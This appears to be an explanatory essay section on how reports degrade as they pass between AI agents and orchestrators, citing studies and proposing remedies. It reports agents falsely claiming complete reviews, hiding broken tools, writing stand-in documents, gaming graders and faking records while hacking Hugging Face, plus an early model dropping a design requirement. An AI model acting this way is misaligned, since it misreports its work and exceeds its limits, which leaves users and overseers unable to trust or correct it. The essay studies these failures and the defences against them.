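A better format can also make up for not knowing the question. The original messages labeled every entry, as in "E017=1". When the researchers used a more compact encoding, the manual fit within the limit, and the agents answered all 50 sampled questions without exchanging the error code first. Asking first did not help a third model, Gemma, which failed to send the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

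In the last test, the researchers compressed all 1,024 entries of a manual into fewer than 256 tokens, so the reader received everything it needed. The larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, but it got all 25 with eight times as much room for reasoning. The three mistakes therefore came from too little reasoning, though someone who saw only the final answers would attribute them to missing information.

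These tasks are artificial and have a single right answer, and Chu and Shen leave open how far the results apply elsewhere. A real subagent may not know which of its many findings the orchestrator will need to combine with another subagent's.

### When a summary is too short

*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) measured compression loss more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 45 questions about how 15 pieces of software behave, working from either the source code or a 180-token summary. It answered 60% correctly from the code and about 9% from the summaries. Whenever it answered correctly from a summary, it also answered correctly from the code.

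The summaries were poor even when Claude wrote them itself, so a more skillful author probably would not have solved the problem at that length. A longer summary, or one written with a particular question in mind, might have solved it.

Short messages do less harm when the next agent needs little from them. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split each task into steps and compared two ways of carrying them out. In one, a single agent did every step and could see all its earlier work. In the other, a separate agent did each step and passed a compressed message to the next. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the separate agents scored than the single agent.

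| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Where an object is and its state | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Web research | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | Little from earlier steps | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Product details and browsing history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
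| Travel plans, fixed requirements | Choices made in all earlier steps | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| Office work | Exact names, times and earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The strongest model gained the least from short messages and lost the most on travel plans that had to satisfy fixed requirements. Yu and colleagues explain that a long history confuses weaker models, so a summary helps them, while a stronger model can use the details that a summary omits. But they inferred how much each task required by looking at its structure rather than measuring it, and several of the differences are small.

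Deliberately leaving the object's location out of the messages in the household tasks reduced success by only 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 for the strongest. The next agent could presumably look for the object itself. An orchestrator with the same tools as its subagents can also recover lost details this way, though doing so takes some of the attention that delegation was meant to save.

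### Reviews that skip files

A subagent that has read only part of its material can say so in one sentence. On Tullock's and Downs's account, it should do so whenever it has room, because it has no career to protect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests whether agents admit such gaps. It defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's record shows it did not do, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened.

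In the OverclaimBench test, agents review large collections of files and write a one-page brief. The five collections include the code of a billing service, which the agent has to check for security flaws, and a set of 240 mathematical proofs. In every task, the agent must also explain how it scoped its review, so an honest account of what it read is part of the job.

Software checked the agents' records to see which files they had touched. The standard was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough to count the whole file as touched. A language model then compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or claimed to have read everything.

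Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs with 12 models. They claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The files fit in the context window. The largest collection would have filled 76% of the smallest window among the commercial models, and the billing service's code only 3.5%. One page may be too short for every finding, but it has room for a sentence about the files the agent did not open. A shortage of attention could explain why agents skipped files, but not why they claimed to have read them.

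These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler tests did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates include only errors that exaggerate the work done, so an agent that touched every file and then wrongly apologized for skipping some would count as having finished.

The researchers planted defects in every collection, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished.

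Agents' reports also left out about 17% of the defects for which the agent had every line it needed in its context. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model only the file with a faulty proof. In some runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model seems to have described the proof it expected, though the researchers call this an interpretation. Bartlett's participants similarly turned a strange story into one that made more sense to them.

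### Delegation and disclosure

In a further 1,200 runs, six models reviewed the same five collections, with instructions either to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents or to do everything themselves.

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
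| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the work. It also reduced the number of misleading reviews from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But the number of incomplete reviews that disclosed a gap fell by a much larger proportion, from about 66 to 12. A user who received an incomplete review from a team was therefore less likely to learn that it was incomplete.

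Delegation may not have made any particular agent less honest. The 195 reviews that teams left unfinished may have had smaller gaps that were harder to notice. The figures also combine two reports, one from each subagent to the orchestrator and one from the orchestrator to the user. An agent that works alone has a record of every file it opened, but an orchestrator has only its subagents' final messages. If a subagent doesn't mention that it skipped a file, the orchestrator may unknowingly pass on the omission. This would fit the rise in the share of incomplete reviews that neither admitted the gap nor claimed to be complete, from 20% without subagents to 44% with them. But an orchestrator that received honest reports and left out the gaps they disclosed would produce the same result.

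### Covering up an obstacle

The files in OverclaimBench were all readable. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents tasks that they could not complete as instructed and checked whether the agents said so. They define upward deception, an idea borrowed from research on employees who mislead their bosses, as a final report that makes a task look successful when the agent's record shows that it failed. The 200 tasks involved five kinds of obstacle, and the table gives averages over 11 models.

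| Obstacle | Reports that hid it |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 63% |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 54% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72% |
| The file to download does not exist | 61% |

In the third row, agents took their answer from the similar file without mentioning the switch. Some agents wrote the missing document themselves and presented it as the one the user wanted. They did this in 22% of tasks without a download tool and 45% of tasks with a nonexistent file. The researchers counted an agent as honest if the document contained any hint that it was a placeholder.

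Reports hid failures partly because many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of reports that hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM. The fixed format therefore explains much of the problem, but about half or more of these reports still hid the failure when agents could write freely.

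Telling agents not to guess and to report anything that went wrong also reduced hidden failures on file-reading tasks, from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. An agent determined to deceive would have little reason to obey the instruction. The drop suggests that many of the agents could recognize the failure and would report it when asked.

Models have improved since these tests, but false reports remain common in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. They separately sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and found that 69% overstated success. That share may be inflated, because users are likely to object when their program still crashes but may never notice when an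 agent understates its success.

Some of these errors look like simple mistakes. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported that there were now 14. It gained nothing from the error, and its own directory listing showed ten.

### Reports that understate progress

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that agents often understate what they have done, which should be rare if they simply wanted to look successful. The researchers asked agents handling customer service tasks to end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. They then compared each label with the actual state of the task.

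GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly identified their stage of the task at least 90% of the time before they had acted and about 88% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle. For the five models that did worst mid-task, between 82% and 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed. Some newer models did worse at the end than in the middle. When the researchers ignored a formatting fault, GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time at the end, when its errors again understated its progress.

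These labeling errors seem closer to inattention, as though the agent had chosen a label early on and not reconsidered it. Lack of space doesn't explain them, since a label takes one word, and a wish for approval doesn't explain a report that makes the agent look slow. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that their results don't reveal the cause.

In one condition of their scripted tests, errors became strongly flattering. With one step left, the researchers removed the tool needed for that step and assigned the step to another system. False reports that the task was complete rose from 6% to 64%, although nothing more had been done. Because the researchers made both changes together, the test can't separate their effects. The models may have treated their own share of the work as the whole task. Subagents would be especially prone to that mistake, since their work is always part of a larger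 task.

Agents can also misjudge results they have just looked up. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents had to decide whether a service had met a deadline. They reported success in 21 of the 23 cases (91%) in which it had missed the deadline, and in 20 of these they had checked the task's state at least once. They also failed to report completion in nine of 33 successful cases (27%). Errors in both directions suggest carelessness, but the difference between the two rates suggests that the agents were also biased toward reporting success.

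### Why agents overclaim

Training could produce such a slant without giving the model any wish to deceive. Suppose a grader sees only the final report and gives ten points if the review looks complete, six if the model admits skipping files, and none if the grader catches a false claim that every file was read. If the grader catches false claims with probability p, a false claim earns 10(1 − p) points on average, which is more than an honest admission earns when p is below 40%. Reading every file would also earn ten points, but on a long task it takes far more work.

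This is an example of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what its developers intended. Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that such a measure would reward overclaiming, including a study in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders rewarding attempts that only looked successful. The company can inspect its own training data, so this is the most direct evidence on the cause, though it concerns an older model. Yang and colleagues report that a model trained to predict the results of an agent's actions began adding assurances of success. An automated judge gave it higher scores, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

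Goal misgeneralization could also lead a model to report unfinished work as finished, even if no grader ever rewarded a false report. On this explanation, training tasks were short enough that the model always did what it said it had done. It could then have learned either to finish the work or to report that the work was finished, since both earned the same reward. The difference would appear only later, when a user gave it a longer task, such as reading 500 documents.

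Both explanations count as learned reporting bias, and OverclaimBench can't distinguish them. Telling them apart would require knowing whether false reports occurred during training and what reward they received. Better graders would help if models had been rewarded for fooling the old ones, but not if the training tasks were all so easy that there were no false reports to catch. Training on harder tasks with a grader that checks the full record would address both causes.

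OpenAI has tried something similar by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, but the benefits seem narrow. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never hid that a file did not exist, which they think reflects OpenAI's efforts to reduce deception. However, it hid a broken reading tool in 62.5% of tasks. In OverclaimBench, 94% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading.

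Inattention explains some errors, such as the miscounted list items and the labels that lag behind the work, better than training does. An agent that has opened 99 of 100 files could also easily overlook the last one and sincerely report that it had read them all. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Overlooking a single file would not produce that pattern. In some of Guo and colleagues' cases, the agent's log showed that it had found no dose for a drug, but the agent then reported a specific dose.

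Guo and colleagues suggest that agents mislead their users partly because models learn to give answers that look helpful and complete, and partly because a failed tool often produces only a short line of text that is easy to treat as a minor glitch. They conclude that agents can mislead users without intending to. *MCAIR* (2026), which presents a method for detecting and correcting false completion reports, also treats them as a mismatch between report and record rather than as evidence of intent.

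Some agents do seem to pursue a good grade for its own sake. Smyth and colleagues describe an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked actions. Faking a record takes planning, so a habit of confident writing would not explain it. If the same aim causes ordinary overclaiming, then agents distort their reports out of self-interest, as an employee might to win a promotion. But an agent that cheats on a difficult hacking test may differ greatly from one that skims a folder of proofs.

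### Between the subagent and the orchestrator

The studies of false reports mostly examined what an agent tells a user, and they don't show how often a subagent misleads its orchestrator. The rates could differ, because developers may have trained a model mainly on reports to people, while an orchestrator may ask for raw results or a fixed format. But a subagent finishes its work with a final message, just as an agent working alone does, so a habit learned in one setting could easily carry over to the other. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), an essay on delegation to AI agents, argues that an agent trained on approval learns what its supervisor accepts instead of the task. Such an agent might also learn what an orchestrator accepts.

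Yang and colleagues describe a case where both handovers are visible. An agent was trying to find out why a program played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, the main agent stated that the component carried no audio, resulting in complete silence, although the evidence had not isolated that component as the cause. The main agent had removed the doubt expressed in the delegated report, the same drift toward certainty that appears when models paraphrase a sentence. A user who saw only the final report would naturally have suspected whoever did the assessment.

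Some reports never arrive, a loss unrelated to compression or bias. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with many subagents, sent out 9,016 tasks in one large test, and about 13% had returned no result when the orchestrator gave its answer. Of the tasks that ended in an error, only 5% failed because of the agents themselves, and most of the rest failed because of network faults, overloaded services and similar problems. An orchestrator that doesn't track its tasks could mistake a missing report for a lack of findings.

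Builders of these systems have also encountered false reports from subagents. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which workers end each attempt by reporting that they are done, are blocked, need more time or consider the task impossible. According to the paper, a worker may say it is done when it isn't, say it is blocked when it could continue, or call a feasible task impossible. Guo and colleagues' agents could hardly have made the last two mistakes, because their tasks were impossible to complete as instructed.

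A direct measurement would compare what a subagent did, what it told the orchestrator, and what the orchestrator told the user. OverclaimBench has the first and third but does not score the subagent's messages to the orchestrator. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tests how a senior agent uses its subordinates' material, but the researchers wrote that material in advance, so it can't show how subagents report their own work. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote their own messages but passed them to the next worker in a chain, and the researchers scored the finished task, not whether each message was true.

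Researchers could use the same records to separate omissions caused by compression from those caused by bias. If a known gap in a subagent's work appeared in a long report but not in a short one, the short report had lacked room for it. If the gap was missing from both, researchers could add a required field for files the subagent did not open, much as Guo and colleagues removed a form that had no space for reporting failure. If the subagent then wrote "none" in that field when its record showed a dozen unopened files, the report's length could not explain the omission.

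## Whether the top tier can detect and repair distortion

A director who receives a distorted report may still be able to find out what happened. Downs argued that leaders need redundant channels and ways to bypass the tiers in between. Without them, leaders can't tell how much the official channel distorts information, though both look inefficient. The water company's director could have an outsider inspect some of the pumps, or phone the worker directly.

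The director can also discount a known slant or ask for messages that are hard to distort, such as a photograph of each seal. Neither remedy needs an extra channel. How well each remedy works depends on the cause of the distortion, so a failed remedy is also evidence about that cause.

Discounting can correct a bias of known size. A director who knows that six officials each added three points to a readiness figure can subtract 18. China's leaders subtracted too little in 1958 because they didn't know how far the harvest figures were inflated. Discounting also can't recover lost details, such as the locked gate. The director might learn from experience that managers usually miss a pump, but not which one. The rates in OverclaimBench imply that about half of all claims to have read every file are false, assuming every agent that opened all the files said so. An orchestrator could use that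 rate to discount such claims, but not to work out which files to open.

A second source can restore what the first left out if the two fail independently. If the manager and an outside inspector each independently leave out the gate 30% of the time, both leave it out only 9% of the time. Two copies of one model are more likely to leave out the same thing.

Phoning the worker recovers whatever the manager removed, for any reason. It can't recover the height of the motors, which the worker never measured.

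A message that is hard to distort protects against rewording, but a manager can still change its numbers, as the officials who inflated the harvest did. A photograph is harder to fake than a number. Software that delivers a subagent's message unchanged, as Anthropic's does, prevents errors in transit but not the subagent's own errors.

| Remedy | Compression loss | Interest-driven distortion | Learned reporting bias |
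|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel | Helps if it covers the same ground | Helps if the sources have different interests | Helps little if both sources are the same model |
| Bypassing a tier | Restores what that tier cut | Removes that tier's slant | Removes that tier's slant |
| Discounting | No help | Corrects a known slant on average | Corrects a known slant on average |
| Hard-to-distort message | Helps only with what the format includes | Helps if someone can check it | Helps if someone can check it |

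### Senior agents that have the evidence

Extra evidence helps only if the person at the top uses it. RI-Bench, the benchmark in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tests this by giving a senior agent its subordinates' material along with the rest of the case file. It covers three institutions whose rules give the senior role a duty toward such material: academic peer review, the US Supreme Court and inquiries by committees of the British Parliament. Eight models completed 12,392 runs.

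In the peer-review test, an agent acting as area chair read a real conference paper, four reviews and the authors' rebuttal, and recommended whether to accept the paper. Another agent, acting as program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, and made the decision. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one review that cited details from the paper argued for it, so an agent that merely counted votes would side with the three.

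In the court test, the lawyers on one side misstated a procedural fact, such as how a lower court had ruled, but the record was correct. In the parliamentary test, two witnesses each made a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample, and the senior agent wrote the committee's report. Agents did each test with and without a short list of the role's duties.

| Failure | Without the list of duties | With the list |
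|---|---|---|
| Siding with the three vague reviews | 48% | 28% |
| Repeating the lawyers' false fact | About 3% | About 3% |
| Citing a witness's claim without either limitation | 47% | 33% |

Lack of access explains few of these failures, because in the median run the agent opened every file. The list of duties added no evidence, yet it often restored the limitations, so the agents had evidently left out many that they could have included. Among 723 claims that agents cited both with and without the list, 139 regained a limitation with it and 51 newly lost both. The agents had no careers to protect, so inattention or a habit from training is a more likely cause of the omissions.

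Three people labeled a sample of the parliamentary reports, and their estimates of how often limitations were lost ranged from 14% to 85%. The test is therefore better for comparing models and instructions than for estimating that rate. In the peer-review test, agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference's actual decision 31% of the time, so the vague reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. With the list of duties, the vague reviews no longer swayed the agents, but the agents also followed a well-argued majority less often, 91% of the time instead of 99%.

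The court result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agents checked the record, since they may have remembered these cases from training. They also tended to avoid the error without mentioning it. They openly corrected the lawyers in only 9% of rulings without the list of duties and 25% with it. A reader of the other rulings would not learn that one side had made a false statement.

Adding another senior tier hardly helped. Without the list of duties, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions on papers with three vague reviews. When told to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Sah and Stiglitz's second screener catches errors by judging independently, which these program chairs rarely did.

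Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a related weakness. Before publication, the company asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 found that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyze such settings, but it did not report how often this happens.

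The underlying records served as a redundant channel in the review. A reader with access to them noticed something missing from the report, which someone who had only the draft could not have done.

### Sending work back

A manager who doubts a report can demand a better one. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this helps. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Each laptop got two reports, from teams with the same roles, models and data. The manager of one team could reject work and order a revision up to twice, while the manager of the other could only comment.

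The power to reject work raised token use by 51.5% and did not improve the reports. A panel of five language models rated reports from teams without this power slightly more useful (4.72 out of 5, against 4.62) and somewhat clearer. Two human readers compared 20 pairs of reports and disagreed with each other, so the difference in quality is uncertain.

The effect on the text is clearer. Reports from teams whose manager could reject work contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than other teams' reports. Their first drafts were no more hedged than those reports, and the extra hedging appeared during revision. The median revised draft kept 88% of the previous text, so the writer mostly softened claims and added qualifications instead of redoing the analysis.

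Such doubt is useful only if it reflects the evidence. It might be welcome elsewhere in a hierarchy, because models tend to turn "may" into "is" when they paraphrase. But a worker who writes that the seals "may be sound" because the manager seemed displeased has given the director less information. Agachan and colleagues did not check whether the evidence justified the hedges, so the revisions may have corrected some overconfidence.

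The researchers conclude that a manager should be able to reject work only when there is something to verify. Their experiment supports this only indirectly. They could check the laptops' specifications against the listings, but 85 of the 86 reports had every specification right, so a manager had almost nothing to correct. They also cite an experiment on a system called OrgAgent, in which hierarchical teams did better on reading comprehension and on questions that require connecting several facts, both of which have short answers that a manager can check.

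Waites's writing system fits the same explanation. Its checker has access to the sources, so it can reject a draft for a specific unsupported claim. When the system had to describe its own features, the checker rejected six drafts in a row because they mixed real features with plausible inventions. Given an impossible assignment, the writer began by making things up, but after five rounds it was moving toward declining the task and proposing alternatives. These two examples come from a working system with no comparison group, so they show only that revision can sometimes make a report more honest.

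### Problems that no report contains

Checking reports can't reveal a problem that nobody has looked for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's models. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

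No software could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

Teams usually missed more cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a model's teams will be safe on another.

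Reviews did not reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had a reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file.

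Teams seem to have done worse on the sepsis task because each programmer worked on one part and often nobody tested the whole. Across all five models, single agents caught more cases than teams, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The difference shrank to four points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the complete software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker on the news task.

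Where nobody ran the complete system, the reports lacked a result because none existed. The same was true at the water company, where every pump report could be accurate and still not cover whether water would reach the motors. Assigning someone to answer the director's original question would help more than checking the reports on the seals.

The written specification seems to have worked differently. By itself, it raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 15 points, but hardly any of that gain came from more testing or repair. The researchers think the specification made the agents more cautious in their individual decisions.

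### Using tiers to keep errors out

Another way to protect the top tier is to let it see less. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, calculated what this costs. Suppose an agent that receives b findings passes on each with probability C·b^(−δ). C is the chance that a finding survives when it has no competition, and δ sets how quickly crowding reduces that chance. If N findings pass through k tiers of agents, and every agent receives the same number of items, then b = N^(1/k). The expected number of findings in the final answer is

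N × (C·b^(−δ))^k = C^k·N^(1−δ).

The number of tiers affects only C^k. Adding tiers makes each agent's context less crowded, but the findings must pass through more summaries, so the total effect of crowding stays exactly the same. Each added tier therefore contributes only another factor of C, much like Williamson's constant loss per link.

He estimated from 600 records of research agents that δ is 0.34 and C is 0.57. Records of other multi-agent systems suggested that about 94% of briefs lead to work that matches the request. Together, these figures imply that each added tier keeps about 54% of the findings.

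In return, the agent at the top reads fewer items that might be wrong. If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that it reads no errors is

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

The table applies both formulas to 100 findings, with an error rate of 2% per item. It also multiplies the number of findings in the final answer by 0.94 for each tier after the first, to allow for briefs that go wrong.

| Tiers of agents | Items the top agent reads | Findings in the final answer | Chance that the top agent reads no errors |
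|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 91% |

The last column assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If one false finding is enough to make a summary false, the chance of ten correct summaries is (0.98^10)^10, or 13%, the same as without subagents. In that case, the extra tier helps only if subagents catch false findings or happen to leave them out.

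The estimated loss is also uncertain. He measured C by checking whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next step, not whether a subagent reported it to an orchestrator. The measure also counts a result as lost when the agent rightly ignored it as irrelevant. However, he estimates that on the same budget, delegating across two tiers delivers more findings than using one when a task involves more than about 400 findings.

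Other experiments do not show whether a central checker generally stops errors from spreading. He cites tests with deliberately faulty agents in which hierarchical oversight held up better than discussion among equals. He also describes *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues tried to predict the performance of 180 configurations across five team designs. Their model explained about 37% of the variation, so a developer has little basis for assuming that a checker that helps on one task will help on another.

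### What each check costs

Every check uses some of the attention that delegation was meant to save, and He's data from programming agents give a rough idea of how much. The average tool result, such as the contents of a file, was about 4,200 characters long, and the average subagent report was about 5,100. A subagent with 22 such results, the median for a Claude Code session, would have about 92,000 characters of evidence. An orchestrator that read all of this evidence would read about 18 times as much text as the report contains.

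| Remedy | What it can recover | What it misses | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on files or evidence | Details that the report leaves out | Facts the subagent never collected | High if the orchestrator reads everything |
| Asking before the subagent reports | Details whose importance the subagent didn't know | Anything the orchestrator doesn't think to ask about | Low |
| Requiring a field for work not done | Gaps the subagent recognizes | Gaps it overlooks or denies | Very low |
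| Spot checks of the record | Widespread false claims | Most isolated omissions | Moderate |

Passing on evidence is the most direct remedy for compression loss. Listing only where each file is takes less space and still lets the orchestrator open the files it wants to check. But the orchestrator has to choose the right files, and RI-Bench shows that agents can open every file and still leave out a witness's limitations.

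Asking a question early takes much less work. If the director asks before the worker leaves whether water could reach the motors, the worker can measure their height on the same visit. Early questions can therefore address the losses caused by a poor brief. Asking them is harder in a taller hierarchy, since Econlib points out that people in a bureaucracy often can't clear up a misunderstanding by talking to the experts directly. At the water company, a question that goes through the manager crosses two links on the way down, and the answer crosses two on the way back. An orchestrator can usually ask its subagent directly.

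If the manager's report had included a field for work not done, the locked gate could have been recorded there. The evidence for such fields in agents' reports is indirect. Agents hid fewer failures when researchers removed a rigid answer format or told them to report anything that went wrong, but they still hid many. A subagent will write "none" if it has learned to sound complete or wrongly believes it has finished. Software could fill in part of the field instead, by comparing the files the subagent was supposed to read with those it opened. This would take almost none of the orchestrator's attention, though a subagent may open a file without reading or understanding it.

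Spot checks often find common problems but usually miss rare ones. If the worker skipped 12 of the 40 pumps, a director who visits four at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one. If the worker skipped only the pump behind the locked gate, the chance is 10%. Checks on agents are not especially quick either, since reading two average tool results takes longer than reading the subagent's whole report.

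With people, spot checks can also prevent false reports, because a manager who might get caught has a reason to be honest. Most subagents have no future pay or promotion to lose, so a check will usually find errors without deterring them. Telling a subagent about the check might still improve its report, but that wouldn't prove that the threat of a penalty caused the improvement, because a list of duties reduced failures in RI-Bench without any penalty.

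Developers can also reduce the need for checks by training models to report more accurately. Anthropic found in its automated tests that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task.

Too much checking can leave no time for the task. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave its models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical protein. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. In two runs, an early version of Opus 5 repeatedly got stuck verifying its own work. It produced 17 unranked designs in one run, after dropping the requirement that they not bind to the similar protein, and none in the other.
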